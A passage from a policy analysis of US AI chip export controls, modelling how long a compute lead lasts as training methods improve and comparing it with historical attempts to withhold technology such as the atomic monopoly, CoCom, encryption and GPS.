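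That expectation weakens the controls because it gives Beijing reason to think that threats and patience work. But it also strengthens them, because it is riskier for Chinese companies to commit to Huawei's chips if a competitor might soon be using better American ones. Supporters of the H200 decision wanted this second effect. Beijing evidently saw it as a danger, which is one explanation for the limits it put on buying H200s.

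Enforcing the November rule will take more political will than enforcing the earlier bans, because it means refusing customers in Malaysia or Singapore as well as in China. The rule costs American chipmakers sales in countries that were among their fastest-growing markets. It also requires BIS, which distanced itself from the rule's authorship in a public statement, to inspect the customer lists of data centres all over the world. It will be clear by the 90-day deadline whether BIS mostly grants or mostly refuses the licences. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, two months before that deadline.

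## Theory: how long a lead lasts when methods improve and spread

Even if the United States never wavered again on export controls, better methods would make the chips it withholds matter less each year for any capability that already exists. The same methods also help the leading country, so how long its lead lasts, and what the lead is useful for, depends on how these two effects combine.

### What efficiency gives the follower and the leader

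Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the making of an AI model into two conversions. A developer first turns money into calculations, and the price and speed of chips determine how many it gets. It then turns calculations into performance, and the quality of its training methods, or algorithmic efficiency, determines how much. With i for dollars, b for the number of calculations and p for performance:

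b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Both conversions improve with time. Training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

An export control reduces the computation a Chinese developer gets for its money if the developer has to smuggle chips or buy slower ones from Huawei. It has much less effect on how capable a model the developer can train with that computation, because training methods are mostly ideas, and published research needs no export licence.

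Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so every developer's models can improve, including the leader's. They imagine a rich laboratory, a middling company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency rises, the laboratory gets X first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the laboratory has gone well beyond X.

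The access effect defeats a permanent veto. To deny China a capability for good, Washington would have to keep Chinese compute below the amount that capability requires, and that amount keeps falling. If a training run takes 25,000 H100s today and better methods cut the requirement sixfold a year, the same result two years later takes about 700 H100s running for the same number of weeks. That is fewer than the roughly 750 that the November 2026 rule lets one data centre provide to Chinese customers without a licence. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the run falls below the limit after a little over three years. A fixed limit on computing power therefore becomes looser relative to any particular capability, even as it becomes stricter relative to the best chips on sale.

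The performance effect can preserve a lead even as methods improve and spread, as Amodei argued after DeepSeek's success. A country could stay ahead this way for decades without permanently denying its rival anything.

The value of such a lead depends on the task. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so extra compute no longer gives an edge there. Where only relative performance counts, a small edge can be worth a great deal, and Pilz and colleagues give high-speed trading and lawsuits as examples. They also warn that a lead may not protect the leader against the capabilities followers eventually gain. Even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

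### From a compute advantage to a lead in months

Efficiency and chips can go into a single quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by how well the methods use it. Suppose the follower has effective compute E, the leader has k times as much, and both totals grow by a factor g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when:

E × g^t = k × E

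t = ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Let the leader have ten times the compute, let compute grow fivefold a year on both sides, and leave methods unchanged for the moment. The lag is then 2.30 ÷ 1.61, or 1.43 years, which is about 17 months. (Fivefold is a little above the trend that Pilz and colleagues cite, a doubling every six months since 2010.)

Better methods shorten the lag even when both sides share them. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to about 10 months. With a sixfold gain, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the lag is about 8 months. The leader's advantage is tenfold in every case, but it equals fewer months of progress when progress is faster. A six-month lead in a fast year may therefore separate the two countries' models by more than a ten-month lead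 in a slow one.

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, a long lead requires a very large advantage. At 15-fold annual growth, doubling the advantage adds three months to the lag, whether the initial advantage is twofold or a hundredfold. A two-year lag requires a 225-fold advantage (15 × 15).

Published estimates of how many months a chip advantage is worth differ mainly because they assume different growth rates for effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows between threefold and tenfold a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, equates a 16-fold advantage with about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That implies growth of about 13-fold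 a year. At that rate, Astral Codex Ten's tenfold advantage would be worth only 11 months.

### How fast methods improve

The growth rate depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. The older estimate is that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The estimate covers the years 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

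Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure by another route. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Then they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = s × ln(compute) + q

In this equation, s is how much capability increases with extra compute, and q is the quality of the methods. Estimating s required models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and training data. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average s was 0.168, while q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute required for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

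Most of the uncertainty comes from s. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold fall each year and the LLaMA 3.1 models a 20-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the two estimates differ so much. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a much higher estimate the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, picks out those that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. In the trend lines through these models, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a median of 16-fold a year and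 a weighted average of about 60-fold. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

MIRI's question is the right one for a follower, which only has to reach what someone has already shown to be possible. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in the discussion of the post that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. But the higher estimate probably overstates it. Later developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts part of the computation from training to use. A country short of chips still needs that computation every time a customer asks a question.

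With compute growing fivefold a year, the competing estimates give these results:

| Yearly gain from shared methods | Origin of the figure | Lag for a tenfold advantage | Advantage needed for a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumed, for comparison | 17 months | 25 times |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 paper | 10 months | 225 times |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 8 months | 900 times |
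| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 7 months | 2,025 times |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected | 6 months | 10,000 times |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | 90,000 times |

Estimates of how fast methods improve range from threefold to 60-fold, but moving from the lowest to the highest only halves the lag. Even if all the estimates were badly wrong, a tenfold advantage would still last between several months and a year and a half. The disagreement does change the prospect of a lead of several years, which is already difficult if methods improve threefold and impossible if they improve 20-fold.

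Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Such data spreads differently from ideas. ChinaTalk reports that leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, and that the makers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower can therefore get the benefit by waiting.

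### When the two sides do not share or grow equally

The formula assumes that both sides learn of every new method at once, but the leading developers have become secretive. As Pilz and colleagues note, OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Suppose the follower gets each method six months late and methods improve sixfold a year. The lag for a tenfold advantage then rises from 8 months to about 11. Secrecy lengthens the lag by less than the delay itself because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

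Distillation shortens the lead, and by ChinaTalk's account, IFP estimates that it removes about half of the 13 months that American compute would otherwise produce. In the formula, halving the lag has the same effect as cutting a 16-fold advantage to a fourfold one, and distillation requires no smuggled chips. ChinaTalk thinks the lead shrinks by more than half, since followers also gain from cheap data, stolen secrets and gossip among researchers. It prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. IFP's estimate is rough because it rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

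The assumption of equal growth matters most for export controls, because they are meant to make growth unequal. If American compute grows fivefold a year and Chinese compute only two and a half times, while both sides share a sixfold annual gain from better methods, the lag starts at 10 months and lengthens by about three months every year. The best theoretical case for the controls is that they need not produce a large gap at the start, because a modest difference in growth accumulates.

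Controls would still only delay China, even if Washington froze Chinese compute at a tenth of today's American level, which no defender of the controls expects. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, China would match today's American frontier after about 15 months through those methods alone. It would also reach each later American advance, but its lag would grow by almost 11 months a year. The freeze would become a veto only if methods also stopped improving or stopped reaching China.

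That conclusion depends on new methods working as well in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues assume this and say they lack the data to test it. If the best methods help only in very large training runs, the follower gains less from them than the formula implies.

A lead would also matter more if capabilities arrived abruptly. Pilz and colleagues observe that some capabilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appear suddenly as compute rises, and that the leader then has a monopoly on them until the next gain in efficiency lets others reach them. Even if the lag is still eight months, during that time one side can do something that the other cannot do at all.

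### AI that speeds up AI research

A steady growth rate is a reasonable assumption as long as people do the research. If AI systems do it, the leader's better models might find better methods, and the leader's growth rate could increasingly exceed the follower's. Suppose American laboratories began to improve their methods 36-fold a year and kept the gains to themselves, while Chinese laboratories stayed at sixfold. The lag would lengthen by about six months a year even if both sides' chip supplies grew equally.

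Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, in which AI improves its own software, which makes it a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating on the chips it already has. Forethought argues that if this is possible, hardware constraints would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

That would be odd support for withholding chips. The United States might pull far ahead, but a Chinese laboratory that later built an automated researcher could start the same process with fewer chips. The outcome would depend on what the United States had done with its head start.

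*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI, gives reasons to doubt the extreme case. It reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past did not simply scale up from small versions. Researchers needed a great deal of compute to develop and test them. If that continues, an automated researcher without chips will spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. The American chip advantage would then speed up discovery as well as training, and withholding chips would slow Chinese research. Greater dependence on chips strengthens the case for controlling them. It also makes a sudden explosion in capabilities less likely, which weakens the case that a short lead will become permanent.

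Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His claim deserves attention because his company sees the evidence from inside, and caution because it sells these systems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of IFP and their colleagues accept that full automation of AI research is approaching but find it less clear how much it will accelerate capabilities.

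Amodei's position has also become harder to keep consistent. In 2025 he argued that a temporary lead might last because AI would help to build better AI. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that Congress set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build ever better successors, because he now thinks it is too dangerous to let run freely. Unless the United States could find another use for a lead of months, such limits would restrain the one process that might have made that lead last.

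### Turning a short lead into lasting power

A lead, however large, does not stop the follower from continuing to work. To turn it into a veto, the leader would have to use what it has built to prevent the rival from building the same thing, by force, by coercion or by becoming so rich that the rival has to accept its terms. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a 2025 interview, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of ten million Nobel Prize winners who can control drone swarms and analyse intelligence. In a January 2026 essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building such a system very probably fell within those years.

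If Amodei is right, a delay that lasts through this period would have the same effect as a veto. But his figure of several years refers to making chips, and the formula shows that a chip shortage sets models back by much less. The leader would have to build the decisive system, learn to trust it and use it against a nuclear power within a period more likely to be months than years.

A rival watching the leader's progress might also threaten to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can already threaten one another's AI projects, for instance by cyberattack. They expect a state that feared another's monopoly on superintelligence to make such a threat, and the threat to deter the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction,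 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a description of where the great powers are heading, not as a call to attack anyone.

If they are right, the country with fewer chips has a kind of veto over the country with more, because breaking a data centre takes much less compute than matching it. Triolo fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which would be a more violent version of the same idea. But this kind of deterrence works only if the rival notices the project in time, can damage it badly enough and is willing to risk a war. Research that accelerates through software alone would be especially hard to deter, since it might not require new buildings or power lines that satellites could photograph. A month after the proposal appeared, MIRI published a post on how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

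Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first, which counts against all these arguments. He studies the industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that rose were those with enough ordinary engineers to spread machine tools, and later computers, across many industries.

Ding's thesis suggests that a lead of months in AI is small compared with the years that firms, hospitals and armies take to reorganise their work. Astral Codex Ten argues that Beijing is planning on this basis, accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win by putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that many accounts of China's advantage in applications mistake official ambitions for achievements.

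Chip controls can still matter if the thesis is right, because wide use of AI also takes chips. If AI Frontiers is right that the controls have hampered wide use more than training, they limit what Ding considers most important. The thesis is weakest for capabilities that don't need wide adoption. A few dozen people can use a model that finds software flaws, and a laboratory can put an automated researcher to work the day it is ready. Much of the disagreement about whether a short lead matters is about whether AI will resemble electricity, which took decades to change factories, or the breaking of an enemy's code, which is useful at once but only until the enemy finds out.

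### Chokepoints and the exit they provoke

The usual vocabulary for describing US chip controls comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence. In their theory, global networks of finance, data and production run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it and cut others off. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, which the United States has used to gather information about its adversaries and to exclude them. The chip supply chain has similar hubs in Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The remote-access rule uses both powers, since it requires suppliers to find out who is renting the chips before BIS decides who may rent them.

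The power lasts only while others stay in the network. The Internet Governance Project, which invokes the theory against the controls, argues that weaponising a hub inevitably erodes its dominance, because those who lose access look for a substitute. "Inevitably" is too strong, since some hubs have no substitute for decades, and EUV lithography may be one of them. But the argument generally holds, and it implies that each use of the chokepoint tends to weaken it.

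The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. Suppose a new control doubles the American compute advantage. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, that lengthens the lead by about two and a half months. Now suppose China responds by investing more in its own chips, and its compute eventually grows sixfold a year instead of fivefold. The extra advantage disappears in just under four years, and China keeps gaining after that. Whether the control is worthwhile depends on how much those months matter and on whether China would have made the investment anyway.

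Countries that Washington did not intend to harm may also look for alternatives to US technology. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed allies that Washington can withdraw access to frontier AI within days. They advise states without a leading developer to protect themselves with open-weight models, shared regional computing and systems that they run at home. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that follows this advice becomes somewhat more dependent on Beijing as it reduces its dependence on the American hub.

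Interdependence gives China chokepoints of its own. Rare earths are the familiar example, but Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom also relies on many data-centre components from China. A state that uses one chokepoint has to consider how many the other side could use in return.

### A lead as room to slow down

All these arguments treat a lead as something to use against a rival, but Amodei has long wanted one for AI safety as well. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he proposed in 2025 that the United States keep a two-year lead through export controls and use part of it to make AI safe. He feared that if the two countries were level, neither would dare to stop for safety.

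*We Must Pace the Frontier* turned this into a programme. Amodei argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models, and that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he accepted, in a passage that Qian quotes, that the pace within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects pass them. He therefore wants the chip controls and measures against distillation to make the lead as large as possible.

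Amodei wants more time than a lead can provide. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, a one-year lead requires a 15-fold advantage and a two-year lead requires the 225-fold advantage worked out above. In his 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said costs were falling about fourfold a year. If all of that came from shared methods, a two-year lead would require a 400-fold advantage. On these numbers, the United States could not slow down alone for as long as he hopes without losing its lead, which may be one reason he also plans to seek an agreement with Beijing.

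ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would set American laboratories back less than this suggests. If they gave up half their compute for frontier work, they would lose only two to three months at the growth rates above, because the same logarithm that makes a long lead require so much extra compute also limits the effect of giving some up. Chinese laboratories would slow down too if they depend on copying, since a six-month delay in releasing American models would leave them with six months' fewer models to learn from. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the follower to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison holds only to the extent that Chinese progress is borrowed, and the article says that much of it is homegrown. Holding back a release also doesn't slow AI down if the laboratory keeps using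 the model internally to build the next one.

Qian replies that no American government will ever judge its lead large enough to give some of it up. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be, nobody could give a number, and their policies implied that a bigger lead is always better. She observes that tests have put American models ahead throughout the past year, yet people still say China is about to win, because when its models don't alarm them they count its electricity, engineers or factories instead. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

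Officials have given her some support. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Trump answered the call for a slower pace by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Both views imply that the US cannot give up any of its lead, however large it is.

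Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the new limits on rented chips and distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If the gap widens and Washington becomes no more willing to slow down, that will support Qian's view that the size of the lead was never the obstacle.

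## Historical cases: earlier attempts to withhold a technology

The formula for a lead depends on growth rates that nobody can yet measure well, but the outcomes of older attempts to withhold a technology are known. Five American attempts since 1945 range from a ban that China got around in little more than a year to an embargo that stayed in force after its target had ceased to exist.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

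The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. It kept the production methods secret and, with Britain, set up the Combined Development Trust to take control of uranium sources in other countries. From 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help process uranium.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces official US forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. In October 1946 intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted there would be one before 1953 and were almost certain there would be none before 1951. By mid-1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. A report of 24 August 1949 repeated those dates, and five days later the Soviet Union tested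 a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, analysts gave mid-1953 again three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test. The monopoly had lasted four years, about half as long as the analysts expected.

Their main mistake was to overestimate the Soviet uranium shortage. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, but geological surveys from before the war suggested that they had little uranium ore. Soviet ore was also often only 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore under American control was at least half uranium.

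Some of the evidence for this reached Washington. Informants at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for separating uranium metal from ore, and there was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts who saw these reports concluded that the programme must be going badly, because the Soviets could not have enough ore for a programme of that size. Analysts who assume that China is short of chips could misread evidence about its AI in the same way.

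The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they assumed, as the worst case, that the Soviets would advance as fast as the Americans had and have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. But the Soviets had spies, published American information and captured German scientists, and they knew that a bomb would work. They followed the Americans even faster on thermonuclear weapons. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites CIA historians who put the first Soviet thermonuclear test only nine months after the American one, although the Soviets did not test a two-stage design like the American bomb until 1955.

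From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use this monopoly to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. This is the closest precedent for the decisive AI lead that Amodei has described.

### CoCom and the Soviet computing lag

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods, including computers and precision machine tools, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no end date and lasted 45 years. According to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, no treaty backed it, and the United States was the only one of its 17 members that controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

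The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the American lead over the Soviet Union by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. The lead was at least three years in internal memory, four to six years in microprocessors and more than ten years in high-performance magnetic storage. Counting quality and volume as well would have added several years. *Time* had reported a similar lead of three to ten years when Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviets in the 1970s.

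The Soviet lag was long, but its length does not show how much of it the embargo caused. The CIA's list of reasons omits the embargo and consists almost entirely of Soviet failings. Central planning left factories short of components, secrecy made institutes duplicate one another's work, managers cared more about quotas than quality, and officials feared that computers would loosen their control of information. Yet the CIA expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese technology, bought or stolen, which suggests that a tighter embargo would have hurt that progress.

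The Soviet Union often found it easier to get foreign technology than to use it. A Japanese company built the Soviets a complete plated-wire memory factory in Yerevan and handed it over in December 1976, the year the company itself stopped making the product. The factory could in principle produce 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were too poor. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

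Restricted technology reached the Soviet Union throughout the embargo. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* draws on Soviet papers known as the Farewell documents, which indicate that Moscow's acquisition programme met more than 3,500 separate requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they acquired was under export control.

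In one especially damaging leak, two suppliers were enough to defeat CoCom's control over machine tools that the Soviet Union needed to make quieter submarines. A spy ring in the US Navy had told the Soviets how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers. But Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use the information, as Gilli and Gilli (2019) explain in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied better machines and controls, which the licensing authorities in both countries recorded as harmless goods. Soviet submarines became quieter. Washington banned imports of Toshiba products, which Galeev and Sastry describe as its only strong response to an evasion.

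Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked for practical purposes, despite its poor enforcement. The CIA's assessment suggests that the Soviet lag in computing restricted wide use much more than the uses Moscow cared about most. The agency judged that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military and civilian projects, but that everyone else, including their allies, would not have enough.

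### Encryption and satellite navigation

Until the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so that adversaries could not use it to make their messages unreadable to eavesdroppers. But an encryption method is mathematics, and the program that applies it is a file anyone can copy. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

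US controls on encryption exports probably slowed the everyday use of strong encryption, since American companies had to sell weakened versions of their software abroad. The controls did little against a determined government, which could hire its own mathematicians.

The United States let anyone use its GPS satellite navigation signal free, but it deliberately made the civilian version less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even Europe, a US ally, preferred to pay for its own satellites because no American promise of access could be fully credible.

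China completed its worldwide satellite navigation system in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. It built this substitute even though it could use GPS for free the whole time. This counts against the argument that selling China good American chips such as the H200 will keep it from making its own. But the substitute took decades, and China might have built it faster if it had lost access to GPS.

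### The supercomputer chips of 2015

In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines served nuclear weapons work. It also refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The department's listing included no estimate of how long the restrictions would hold China back.

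In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and held it for two years. It ran on processors designed in China and reached 93 petaflops (93,000 trillion operations a second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's score.

This episode is weaker evidence against export controls than critics suppose. A processor takes years to design, and an earlier Sunway machine had used Chinese processors in 2011, so the new chip must have been well into development before the refusal. TaihuLight was also weak at moving data, and it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a second standard test that depends more on memory and is closer to much scientific work. The ban did not keep China from the record, but it delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2, which arrived about two years late with a Chinese chip in place of Intel's.

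In 2015, the United States was also withholding only a product. It had no broad rules like those since 2022, which stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad and Chinese factories from buying American tools.

### Why some technologies have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli think that copying a weapon was easier than inventing it in 1900, but that this is no longer true of the most advanced weapons. Copying saves effort only if the follower can use foreign knowledge without first building a whole industry, and only if that knowledge spreads between countries. They argue that growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 needed 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 needs 5.6 million.

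Engineers learn much of how to make such a machine work by trial and error, and they cannot fully write it down. This tacit knowledge is spread across thousands of people, so a defector or spy can take only a fraction of it. Even the original maker can lose it. When the US Navy needed more of a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it found few records and almost none of the old staff, and it took ten years to relearn how to make the material.

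One of the two rivalries Gilli and Gilli compare is the naval race between Britain and Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany matched the ship within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade's experience of building warships and its navy had ignored reports of the new design for two years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

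China had far more in its favour when it set out to build a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy grew more than thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, its military budget rose about tenfold, and its hackers stole American designs on a far larger scale than German spies could have. Two decades later, Gilli and Gilli judged its fighter still inferior to the American F-22.

Engines were a large part of China's trouble. The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) explains that an error of a tenth of a millimetre can make a modern jet engine stall. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) found that China's J-20 fighter was still flying with an interim engine while the intended one underwent flight tests, more than 17 years after the F-22 entered service. A Chinese spy had been recruiting experts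 from GE Aviation and other companies since at least 2013.

Advanced lithography is a similar case. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn EUV from a laboratory idea into a machine for mass production. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which had once matched or led ASML, never managed it. EUV is hard to copy even without export controls, and ASML's lead was established long before the attempt to keep the machines from China began in 2018.

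The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects to the choice of cases because the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. It suggests that a fairer modern parallel would be precision-guided munitions, which also combine existing parts and which China has mastered better than stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China also lags in jet engines and aerospace software, so the difficulty goes beyond stealth. Even so, how long a lead lasts may depend more on the kind of technology than on the century.

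### What the long leads have in common

The table compares the cases on four features. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Time until the rival had its own | Tacit skill | Specialised suppliers | Cost of making a copy | Rival's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | No real gap | Little | None | Almost nothing | Little needed |
| Dreadnought | 3 to 5 years | Little | Some | High | High |
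| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Some | Some | Very high | Almost unlimited |
| Satellite navigation | About 25 years (China) | Some | Some | Very high | Steady |
| Computers | The Soviet Union never caught up | Much | Many | High | High but divided |
| Engines for stealth fighters | Over 17 years | Much | Many | High | High |
| EUV lithography | Not yet | Much | Many | Very high | High |

The length of a lead correlates most closely with how much tacit skill the technology requires and how many suppliers it depends on. These two tend to go together, because each supplier has its own unwritten methods and a follower has to learn all of them. Cost alone explains little, since the atomic bomb was enormously expensive and the Soviet Union still had one four years after the United States.

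A rival's willingness to spend matters most when money can buy what it lacks. Stalin's engineers could make up for poor ore by processing more of it, and China could launch more satellites. Spending has helped much less with jet engines, where rivals lack experience. The long lead in satellite navigation is unusual because the technology involves few secrets. It probably lasted because nobody was in a hurry to build an alternative while GPS was free.

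### Where chips and models belong

AI chips resemble the technologies in which leads lasted a long time. Making them takes hundreds of steps that engineers refine by experience, and the knowledge is spread across many companies. A Chinese factory with every TSMC drawing would still need years of trial and error. Meanwhile, the leading companies would keep improving their chips, as American companies did while the Soviets copied their microprocessors. The Soviet copies appeared four to seven years after the originals.

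But a chip is useful even to people who can't make one. If a buyer can smuggle or rent it, the tacit knowledge needed to make it no longer protects the leader. CoCom's controls leaked this way, though the Soviet system wasted much of what got through. China is less likely to waste what it gets. Galeev and Sastry point out that China, unlike the Soviet Union, sells to the world and has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, and that Beijing is trying to stop its provinces from competing wastefully. The long leads are therefore good evidence that China will struggle to make the best chips, but weaker evidence that it will struggle to obtain some.

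AI models have more in common with encryption and the bomb. Their weights are a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. Chinese laboratories also learn from each American release that a capability is possible, and the same certainty helped Soviet physicists. The Chinese laboratories are close behind, and Gilli and Gilli find that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there". Engineers on the F-117, the first stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost, so a hint at that stage can be very valuable. Laboratories that are months behind can get such hints through distillation.

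AI models differ from encryption in two ways. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the leading laboratories have accumulated know-how that money alone cannot buy, although it seems to spread faster than the know-how of engine makers because researchers change jobs and talk. Serving a frontier model to a whole country also takes a great many advanced chips, whereas any home computer could run an encryption program. Any lasting power Washington has over models probably comes from the chips.

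### How far a few cases can be trusted

Jet engines show that a determined rival doesn't always catch up quickly, and the atomic bomb shows that secrecy and control of a raw material don't guarantee a long lead. But these cases can't be used to estimate the odds for AI, because they are all famous attempts, and historians seldom write about minor controls that worked quietly or failed unnoticed. The choice of parallel can also determine the conclusion, since guided bombs suggest a different answer from stealth fighters.

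The common view that governments overrate their technological leads has a narrow basis, because a long series of dated official forecasts exists only for the American atomic monopoly. In computing, the CIA expected in 1985 that the American lead over the Soviet Union would grow slightly during the rest of the decade, and the Soviet Union never caught up.

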